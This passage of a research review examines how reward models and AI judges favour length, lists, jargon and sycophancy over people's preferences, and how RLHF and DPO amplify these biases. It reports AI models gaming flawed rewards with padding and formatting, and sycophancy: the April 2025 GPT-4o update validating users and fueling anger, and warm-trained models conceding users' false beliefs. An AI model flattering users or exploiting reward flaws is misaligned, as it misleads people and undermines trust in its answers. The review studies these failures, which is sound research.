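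The verbose solutions are rewrites and the incorrect ones are not, so the rewriter's style may explain part of these changes in score. A small model could also introduce mistakes when expanding a solution, which would justify some of the penalty.

Lu and colleagues reduced the first problem with a double rewrite like RATE's. They had a language model lengthen a response without changing its facts or stance, then shorten the longer version. In one example, a response to a question about why the Kardashians are so famous, the long version has about 170 words and the short one about 110. The cuts are mostly phrases such as "undeniably" and "and other diverse arenas", but the short version also drops a mention of spin-offs and a remark about the importance of images and narratives.

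An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters appears to have preferred the longer version in most pairs, choosing the shorter one only 24.6% of the time. A 2-billion-parameter model appears to have chosen the shorter version 29.8% of the time. The paper's table calls these figures "accuracy" without stating which version counts as correct, but the surrounding text implies that it is the shorter one. The figures cover only prompts about general helpfulness.

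When the same 9-billion-parameter model chose between a long on-topic version and a long one that drifted slightly off the subject, it picked the on-topic version exactly half the time. Hu and colleagues' AI judge was much better at rejecting irrelevant material, though their irrelevant answers were also more extreme.

Lu and colleagues then trained reward models with an extra term that favours responses from which a decoder can recover the prompt's intent. The new 9-billion-parameter model chose the shorter version 48.0% of the time and the on-topic version 64.2%. They treat 48% as a success because it shows almost no preference for either length. But if two answers say the same thing, the shorter one is usually better, so an ideal reward model should probably choose it more than half the time.

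*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a similar idea, rewarding a response when another model can reconstruct the user's instruction from it. The paper reports that responses did not get longer during training, and argues that extra text helps only when it is on topic. However, an answer that begins by restating the question would make the question very easy to reconstruct, even though the restatement adds nothing to the answer.

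### Why longer mathematical answers can score lower

Data curation may not explain the penalty for long solutions in Fein and colleagues' test. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, baseline reward models trained on mathematical preference pairs gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions, even though all the solutions compared were correct.

One possible reason is that wrong solutions are sometimes longer, because a model that has gone wrong keeps writing. In Fein and colleagues' sample, incorrect solutions averaged 13 words more than correct ones. If the training pairs have the same pattern, a reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of error. Length would then be a useful clue on average, but the reward model would also give a lower score to a correct solution that shows every step.

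The study also grouped solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the new model, which separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. It was 0.12 for ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, and 0.09 for a model trained to avoid differences between length groups. So the two methods designed to remove length bias left more of it than the general method did.

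A flat line is a good sign because it shows that length doesn't predict the score, but it doesn't show that padding a particular solution would leave its score unchanged. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a reward model may score those solutions lower because it assigns them a lower probability of being correct, which could hide a preference for length.

Whether a reward model favours or penalises extra length therefore depends on both the task and the model. DeBERTa rewarded padding on the same mathematics problems where the newer models penalised it. The penalty may not be limited to mathematics, since long answers also tend to lose in the Focus subset of RewardBench 2.

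Changing the training data can also shift the preference for long answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to training pairs with a longer chosen response and more weight to pairs with a longer rejected one. The retrained reward model did better on the hard cases in RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a plain correct response competes with a more elaborate wrong one. This supports the view that the preference comes partly from an imbalance of length in the training pairs.

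### How much of the length effect is verbosity?

A researcher could measure how much of the gain comes from length by making two longer versions of the same answer, equal in length, one with padding and one with useful material. If the padding raised the score by 0.3 and the useful material raised it by 0.9, length would account for about a third of the gain from a good longer answer. Hu and colleagues varied the content, while Fein and colleagues and Lu and colleagues tried to hold it fixed, but none of them ran both comparisons on the same answers and reward model, so there is no reliable percentage to report.

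Length itself is probably a substantial part of why reward models trained on ordinary preference data favour long answers. The few details that shortening removed can't easily explain a preference for the longer version in three quarters of pairs. This may not be true of every model. In RATE's small sample, for example, lengthening an answer hardly changed ArmoRM's score.

For the newest curated models, a positive correlation between length and score is poor evidence that they reward padding. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B shows this correlation on RewardBench 2, yet Fein and colleagues class it among the models that penalise verbosity on mathematics problems. Its higher scores for long answers more likely reflect the content of those answers or the prompts they respond to.

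There is least evidence for open-ended questions, where length matters most and there is no answer key. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure there. People would have to judge whether the padded and shortened versions say the same thing, and which they would rather read. The padding in these tests came from language models, which tend to add formal phrases and sweeping conclusions when they lengthen an answer, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for that style.

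## Do reward models and AI judges lean on these features more than people do?

A model's preference for a feature is an error only relative to a standard, which is usually how a majority of people vote on the same pairs. If a reward model picks the bulleted version of an answer nine times out of ten and people do too, the model has simply learned what they like. Votes on other pairs are not a suitable standard. For example, the Arena's length coefficient is based on answers people saw in ordinary use, where longer answers often contained more information.

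In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the altered pairs. The rewording tests in SEAL and reWordBench did not include such judgments.

### Skew and miscalibration

Their test uses counterfactual pairs, each with a base version y of a response and a version y′ in which a rewriter has amplified one feature. They calculate two rates over N pairs:

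Skew rate = (1/N) Σ 1[r(y′) > r(y)]

Miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |1[r(y′) > r(y)] − h|

Here r is the reward model's score, 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if most people chose the amplified version and 0 if they didn't. For an AI judge, the judge's choice replaces the comparison of scores. People's skew rate is the average of h.

Suppose a rewriter pads ten answers, and a reward model and a group of voters choose between the long and short versions.

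| Pairs | Model chooses | People choose | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Long | Short | 4 |
| 5–6 | Long | Long | 0 |
| 7 | Short | Long | 1 |
| 8–10 | Short | Short | 0 |

The model's skew is 60%, people's skew is 30%, and the miscalibration rate is 50%. Matching people's skew would not be enough to fix the miscalibration. A model that chose the long version only in pairs 8, 9 and 10 would also have a skew of 30%, but it would disagree with people in six of the ten pairs.

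If a model with skew m chooses independently of people with skew h, the miscalibration rate expected by chance is m(1 − h) + h(1 − m). In the example this is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, so a model with a rate of 50% has learned almost nothing about which padded answers people like.

### Five features, with votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. They did not test sentiment, though their sycophantic answers are also warmer in tone. GPT-4o wrote the responses, then altered them using RATE's double rewrite.

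The tests for length, structure and jargon used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy tests used generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness tests used research questions about language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs from the developer Skywork. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. Three workers recruited through Prolific voted on each pair of responses, with ties allowed, and had to justify their choice. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers voted on those themselves.

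| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Reward models' miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 44% or less |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models' | about 61% | over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration across the five features, which was 39.4%.

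Structure has by far the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration. On these questions, people liked lists as much as the reward models did, so the 89.5% figure isn't evidence of an error.

The reward models usually chose the longer version, while people usually chose the shorter one. This fits the evidence that people like longer answers mostly for their content, since these rewrites were supposed to add only length. However, the rewrites sometimes added content too. In the paper's illustration, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

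The reward models chose the jargon-filled version slightly less than half the time, so they had no overall preference for jargon, but they lacked people's strong dislike of it.

For sycophancy, the reward models were close to people, but the AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges were also highly miscalibrated for length and vagueness.

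The vagueness result may partly be about formatting. In the paper's example, the specific answer is written in paragraphs, while the vague one is a list of points with headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Reward models that choose the more structured version nine times out of ten might be responding to its layout. This is only one example, so checking how often this happened would require counting the lists in the vague and specific versions.

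The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake, because people would hardly have favoured one version so consistently if both had kept their lists.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Three votes are an unreliable standard when people disagree. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so even a dataset with no unanimous votes would score 67%. For length, the rate was 71.9%, so voters were unanimous on only 16% of the pairs (0.16 + 0.84 × 2/3 = 0.72). Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie.

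The same calculation gives 22% for sycophancy, 32% for jargon and 42% for structure. It gives 57% for vagueness, but the voters for that feature were researchers who knew what the study was testing.

So the majority vote on any single length pair is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. The pairs taken together are much stronger evidence that people lean toward the shorter version. After dropping ties and three-way splits, 89 length pairs remained, and people chose the longer version in 30 of them (34%). The 95% range is roughly 24% to 44%, well below the reward models' 60%.

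Noise of this kind raises the miscalibration rate even for an excellent model. If 70% of people prefer the shorter version in each pair, a majority of three people will choose it 78% of the time, so a model that always chose it would have a miscalibration rate of 22%.

If the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two skew rates for jargon would give a miscalibration rate of 49%. The actual rate was over 50%, so the models seem to have done no better than chance at identifying the answers in which people would accept jargon. For length, the chance rate is 53% and the actual rate was 44% or less, so the models did somewhat better than chance.

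Skew rates have a different problem, because a reward model always gives the same text the same score, while voters vary. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people prefer the structured version. A majority of three voters will then favour it in 65% of pairs. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would score the structured version 0.41 higher, the Bradley–Terry lead for 60%, and so would choose it in every pair. Its skew would be 100% against people's 65%, even though it does not exaggerate their preference.

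This could account for part of the gap between AI judges and people on sycophancy, where people were evenly split. It can't account for the results on length or jargon, where people mostly rejected the amplified version. A model that had learned those preferences perfectly would probably have had an even lower skew than people did.

### Did the training data cause it?

To look for a source of this reliance on surface features, Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled the features in 2,500 response pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

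On the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between each feature and the choices made, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences, which understates the result, because on average the models favoured the features and people mildly disliked them.

In their interpretation, reward models turn small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences. For structure, a lean of 65.5% in the training data became a skew of 89.5% in the models, but people also preferred structure about 90% of the time on the counterfactual pairs. Responses in ordinary pairs differ in accuracy, completeness and much else, so a list often loses for other reasons. In counterfactual pairs, nothing else differs, so even a small bonus for lists decides every pair. You'd therefore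 expect the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% from a model that weighs structure correctly.

The models also did not amplify the lean towards jargon in their training data. They chose jargon in 47.5% of the counterfactual pairs, compared with 54.4% for people in the training data. People's choices changed more, falling to 20.9% in the new votes. In ordinary data, jargon may often come with expertise, which people value. GPT-4o's rewrites added jargon without expertise, and the reward models did not distinguish between the two cases. They made an error by treating jargon as a sign of quality, but they need not have exaggerated how often the two go together.

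Length provides the strongest evidence that the labels don't fully explain the models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new votes, which favoured shorter answers. If so, the models' preference for length can't simply be the result of people choosing longer responses more often in the training data. The models might have learned it from another feature that accompanies length, or it might come from the language models that developers turned into reward models.

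All four reward models learned from the same collection, so the study has no comparison with models trained on different data. The same researchers later retrained them on pairs in which the amplified version loses, and every skew rate fell. This shows that new data can change a preference, but not where the original preference came from.

### Style against correctness

Another way to avoid relying on popular taste is to judge responses by correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the safety prompts, a refusal counts as correct if the request is harmful, and an answer counts as correct if the request only sounds harmful. GPT-4o produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown.

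Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. In the "easy" ones, the correct response does, and in the "normal" ones the styles match. Guessing would score 50% on each type.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

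Later studies have repeated the test on newer reward models, including Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, and Skywork's developers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
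| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The model in the first row had the best overall result in 2024, but its hard score was below chance. The 8-billion-parameter model in the last row almost eliminates the problem on this benchmark. Its developers trained it on 26 million curated pairs, plus discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed. A high hard score doesn't rule out style bias, however. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it seems to have favoured plain answers.

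The strong result is far from typical. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports the newest scores. Its five reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 52.5% on the hard comparisons. Safety prompts raise that average, because they make up a third of the prompts and their right and wrong responses are easy to tell apart. The models averaged 85% on safety, 41% on mathematics, 32% on code and 26% on chat.

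These scores show that style often outweighs correctness in a reward model, but not whether it does so more than in people, because nobody collected human votes on the pairs. In the chat prompts, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so a voter who missed the single planted error might well choose the longer answer too.

Liu, Miao and colleagues do use human votes in another test, *Arena-StyleConflict*. They collected 1,000 pairs of responses from the Arena in which the voter chose the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The five reward models agreed with the voter only 32.8% of the time, and the worst agreed 20.3% of the time.

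This result can't show whether reward models lean on style more than people do, because of how the pairs were selected. If 60% of voters favoured the longer response in every pair, the test would contain only the votes of the other 40%, and a reward model that had learned the majority's preference perfectly would score 0%. A fair test would also include the pairs in which voters chose the longer response, and check whether the model chose it more often than they did.

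### JudgeBiasBench: length and sentiment

The best recent data on sentiment comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), in which Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested 11 AI judges and 7 reward models on JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of responses that people had already judged. For features such as length and sentiment, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove or weaken the feature in the better response and add it to the worse one, while trying to keep everything else the same.

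Their bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong after this change. Leaving out the pairs that a judge initially got wrong helps separate bias from an inability to recognise the better answer.

| Judge or reward model | Length | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 51.4% |
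| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 8.6% |

Length had a larger effect than sentiment on 17 of the 18 models, and the exception, Prometheus, was nearly tied. The average reversal rates in this test were 33% for length and 15% for sentiment. Models that were accurate on the unaltered pairs were not necessarily less sensitive to the changes. The last model in the table was about as accurate on those pairs as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but more than twice as sensitive to the changes overall.

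Sun and colleagues found a similarly modest effect for politeness. Adding minor polite phrases to the worse responses lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 65.5% to 61.0%.

Some of the reversals in JudgeBiasBench were not caused by the added feature. Across all 12 of its tests, which also cover factors such as response order, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from a correct choice to a wrong one 384 times and from wrong to correct 291 times. If the added features were the only cause, very few changes should go from wrong to correct. Most of Claude's reversals were probably close calls, so the published rates overstate the bias of strong judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, changed from correct to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to correct only 118 times.

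Zhou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the altered pairs, and kept only those in which it still preferred the response people had originally chosen. Of the 500 pairs for each feature, 397 remained for sentiment but only 291 for length. Lengthening may often have made the worse response better, or the extra length may have swayed Gemini. New human votes on the discarded pairs would settle this.

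In the newest results, Liu, Miao and colleagues' five reward models averaged 67.0% accuracy on the seven tests that change the wording or layout of the responses.

### Are crowd workers a good standard?

Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison depends on crowd workers' votes, and those workers may respond to surface features themselves. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe a claim if the writer sounds confident, and that complex language may make the writer seem knowledgeable. If that were the main influence on the Prolific workers, they should have liked the jargon. They rejected it in four pairs out of five, so at least for jargon, the votes went against the suspected bias.

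The evidence that people also lean on surface features is stronger for length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators chose the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length. The better outputs were usually longer, so this may not be a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues separated length from quality more clearly by showing workers versions that differed mainly in length, and the workers preferred the shorter ones.

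More fundamentally, people may have different priorities, which would leave no single right answer for a model to match. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare responses on individual qualities and then pick an overall winner. Pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time about the qualities but only 62% about the winner. The study covered 23 cases, most chosen because AI judges had disagreed on them, so the exact gap won't generalise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from existing preference datasets. They attribute most disagreements to factors such as unclear tasks and response style, and argue against treating them as noise.

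With only three voters, the majority depends partly on whose priorities happen to be in the sample. Jargon is an obvious example, because GPT-4o was told to write for "a technically proficient audience" but the voters were members of the public. Engineers might have accepted more jargon, and the reward models' lack of a strong preference about it might have suited them better.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI models, reports that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. Yet Prolific concludes that training a model on the combined votes would still make it sycophantic. Its attempts to predict individual preferences levelled off at 66% accuracy, and demographics explained only about 1% of how people judged, so replacing one representative crowd with another would probably not remove much of the disagreement.

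Better guidance and tools can improve annotators' labels, at least where there are facts to check. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and a description of what mattered in each task, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' workers had a task designed to take three or four minutes, so they may have missed factual errors introduced during rewriting.

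More votes per pair would help most with questions of taste. With thirty voters instead of three, researchers could compare the share of people who prefer the longer version with the reward model's predicted probability that it is preferred. If the model predicts 80% and only 55% of people prefer the longer version, the model is giving length too much weight, even though it picks the same winner as the majority.

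## What happens when a model is trained on such a reward?

A bias in a reward model matters most when developers use its scores to train a policy. Training applies the bias to thousands of responses, rather than to a single pair being ranked, and makes the higher-scoring kinds more common each time. A bias too weak to decide most comparisons can therefore show up regularly in the trained policy's responses.

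### How selection multiplies a small bonus

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In an invented example, a model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to length. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.3 points for every 50 words. This bias is slight. If two equally good answers differ by 50 words, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer one a 57% chance of being preferred.

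If length and quality both follow a normal distribution, the winners look like this:

| Answers to choose from | Average length of the winner | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | 0 |
| 4 | 215 words | 0.99 |
| 16 | 225 words | 1.69 |
| 100 | 236 words | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 247 words | 3.10 |

With 100 candidates, about 77% of the winners are longer than the original average. Quality still improves a lot, because the candidates differ so much in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were only 0.2 points, the winner out of 100 would average 304 words and be just 0.28 points better. The length bonus does more damage when the model's answers are all about equally good, because length then mostly decides which one wins.

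Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, while best-of-n only chooses among answers it already writes. In the invented example, the ideal policy's factor of exp(r/β) raises the average length by 0.3/β standard deviations. The average is 230 words when β is 0.5, 350 when it is 0.1, and 500 when it is 0.05. The formula also predicts that quality will rise by 10 points at a β of 0.1, which no real model could achieve. Almost any model can write a longer answer, though, so length is likely to account for more of the gain in reward than the formula predicts.

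*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised case for sycophancy, assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. Its experiments support the predicted direction of the change. According to the paper, real reward models and training are approximate, which could alter the size of the effect.

### Length in trained policies

The best-known early measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with artificial preference labels). Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59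 to 94 on RLCD.

To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. If training had only made answers longer, scores within each range would not have risen. Gains within ranges made up 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so the model had less room to raise its reward by writing more.

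The 2% figure is not very reliable, because the WebGPT answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap and gave a figure of 15%. The method also counts any useful information that made an answer longer as an effect of length. Even so, most of the improvement on two of the three datasets came with longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and reduced the reward as answers got longer or shorter than that. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's, with average lengths in tokens.

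| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training a model with the length formula as its reward worked about as well as using a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. On WebGPT, using the reward model produced answers that were almost twice as long but scored only 2 points higher.

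The judges were not responding to length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length formula did, but brought little or no benefit. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also cut its win rates, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive writing. If so, a reward for length can produce some improvement when something else blocks the easiest ways of adding words.

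The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. The bias towards length had therefore already grown before reinforcement learning began.

Direct preference optimization has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on hh-rlhf and on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in hh-rlhf and 8% longer in the summary dataset. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts.

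Many of these answers were longer than almost anything in the training pairs, and Park and colleagues link the problem to this extrapolation. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the policy gets no labels on the overlong answers it starts to produce. For example, the pairs may show that a 60-word answer usually beats a 50-word one, but not that a 300-word answer is worse.

Later work attributes part of the length bias to DPO itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a corrected version that made outputs 10–40% shorter while improving performance. A plausible reason for the sensitivity is that a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response gives training more terms to change. If so, balancing the lengths of responses in the data might not be enough to remove the bias.

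Answers do not necessarily get longer, however. Training on the newer reward models that penalised padded mathematics solutions in Fein and colleagues' test would presumably make a model's answers shorter.

### Lists, bold text and goblins

A formatting bias is easier to trace from the data to the policy because experimenters can add it to the data deliberately. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every response with lists or bold text from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted response always won, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting.

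| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, there were no more than about 500 planted pairs. The result is striking, but the experiment made the bias unusually easy to plant. All other formatted responses had been removed, so the planted pairs were the only evidence about lists and bold text, and the formatted response won in every one. In ordinary data, many responses with lists also lose, so a few hundred extra pairs should have less effect.

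The researchers then used a reward model with both biases to choose among answers from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Moderate increases are expected here, because selection can only choose among answers the model already produces.

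Training had a much larger effect. The training runs started from a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, this starting model wrote all the answers, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. In iterative DPO, the partly trained model wrote new answers for each of three rounds.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
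| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Iterative DPO and PPO amplify the bias more than offline DPO because they score the policy's own latest answers. Once bold text becomes more common, more of the next round's candidates contain it, and the reward model can reward it again. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't have this feedback loop. Both kinds of DPO used the same number of prompts, so extra data can't explain the gap between them.

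The planted pairs may not be the only cause of these habits, since ordinary preference data can evidently produce them too. Zhang and colleagues also list two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using larger preference datasets with no planted pairs. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers and the other used lists in 57.4%. The habits did not make the policies worse overall. The iterative DPO model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%.

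OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that called for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

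The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, a later stage in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Some of these examples came from earlier models. A new model can therefore learn a habit by imitation, even after developers have removed the reward that created it.

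### Training a model to sound warm

No comparable experiment has built a small preference for cheerfulness into a reward model and measured the tone of the resulting policy. The strongest recent evidence about warmth comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which examines what else changes when a model learns to sound warmer. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or preference pairs.

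The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes an experiment on five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. A language model rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep their content, and the five models were trained to imitate the rewrites. The dataset was small, with 3,667 pairs of messages.

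The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these increases, so it must come from particular models or harder conditions.

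In one of those conditions, the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. The warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent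 effect.

The study defines warmth much more broadly than positive sentiment. Its definition includes empathy, informal language and "validating language", which is already close to agreeing with the user. A rewriter that makes a correction sound validating may also soften the correction, so the models could have learned to concede factual points directly from the rewrites. The results show that training for warmth, as a developer might ordinarily request it, can bring other changes that standard tests miss, but not that a cheerful opening makes a model less accurate. If preference training made a policy warmer in this sense, it would be reasonable to worry about the same side effects, but someone would have to test for them separately.

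### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI included user feedback in the reward for an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

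The relative weights of the signals can matter more than any one signal. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points for endorsing a user's bad plan, while the thumbs signal adds 0.8. With weights of 90% and 10%, endorsing the plan lowers the total reward by 0.37 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises it by 0.02. Although this increase is small, training will now make endorsements more common instead of rarer.

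OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive user data, but this data measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on user approval.

This episode is good evidence about sycophancy but only weak evidence about sentiment, though people sometimes cite it as a case of excessive cheerfulness. According to OpenAI, the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". These are all ways of getting the user's approval, but a response that joins in a user's anger has a negative tone.

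The GPT-4o update is also weaker evidence about causes than it might seem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in general.

### Tuning to Arena votes

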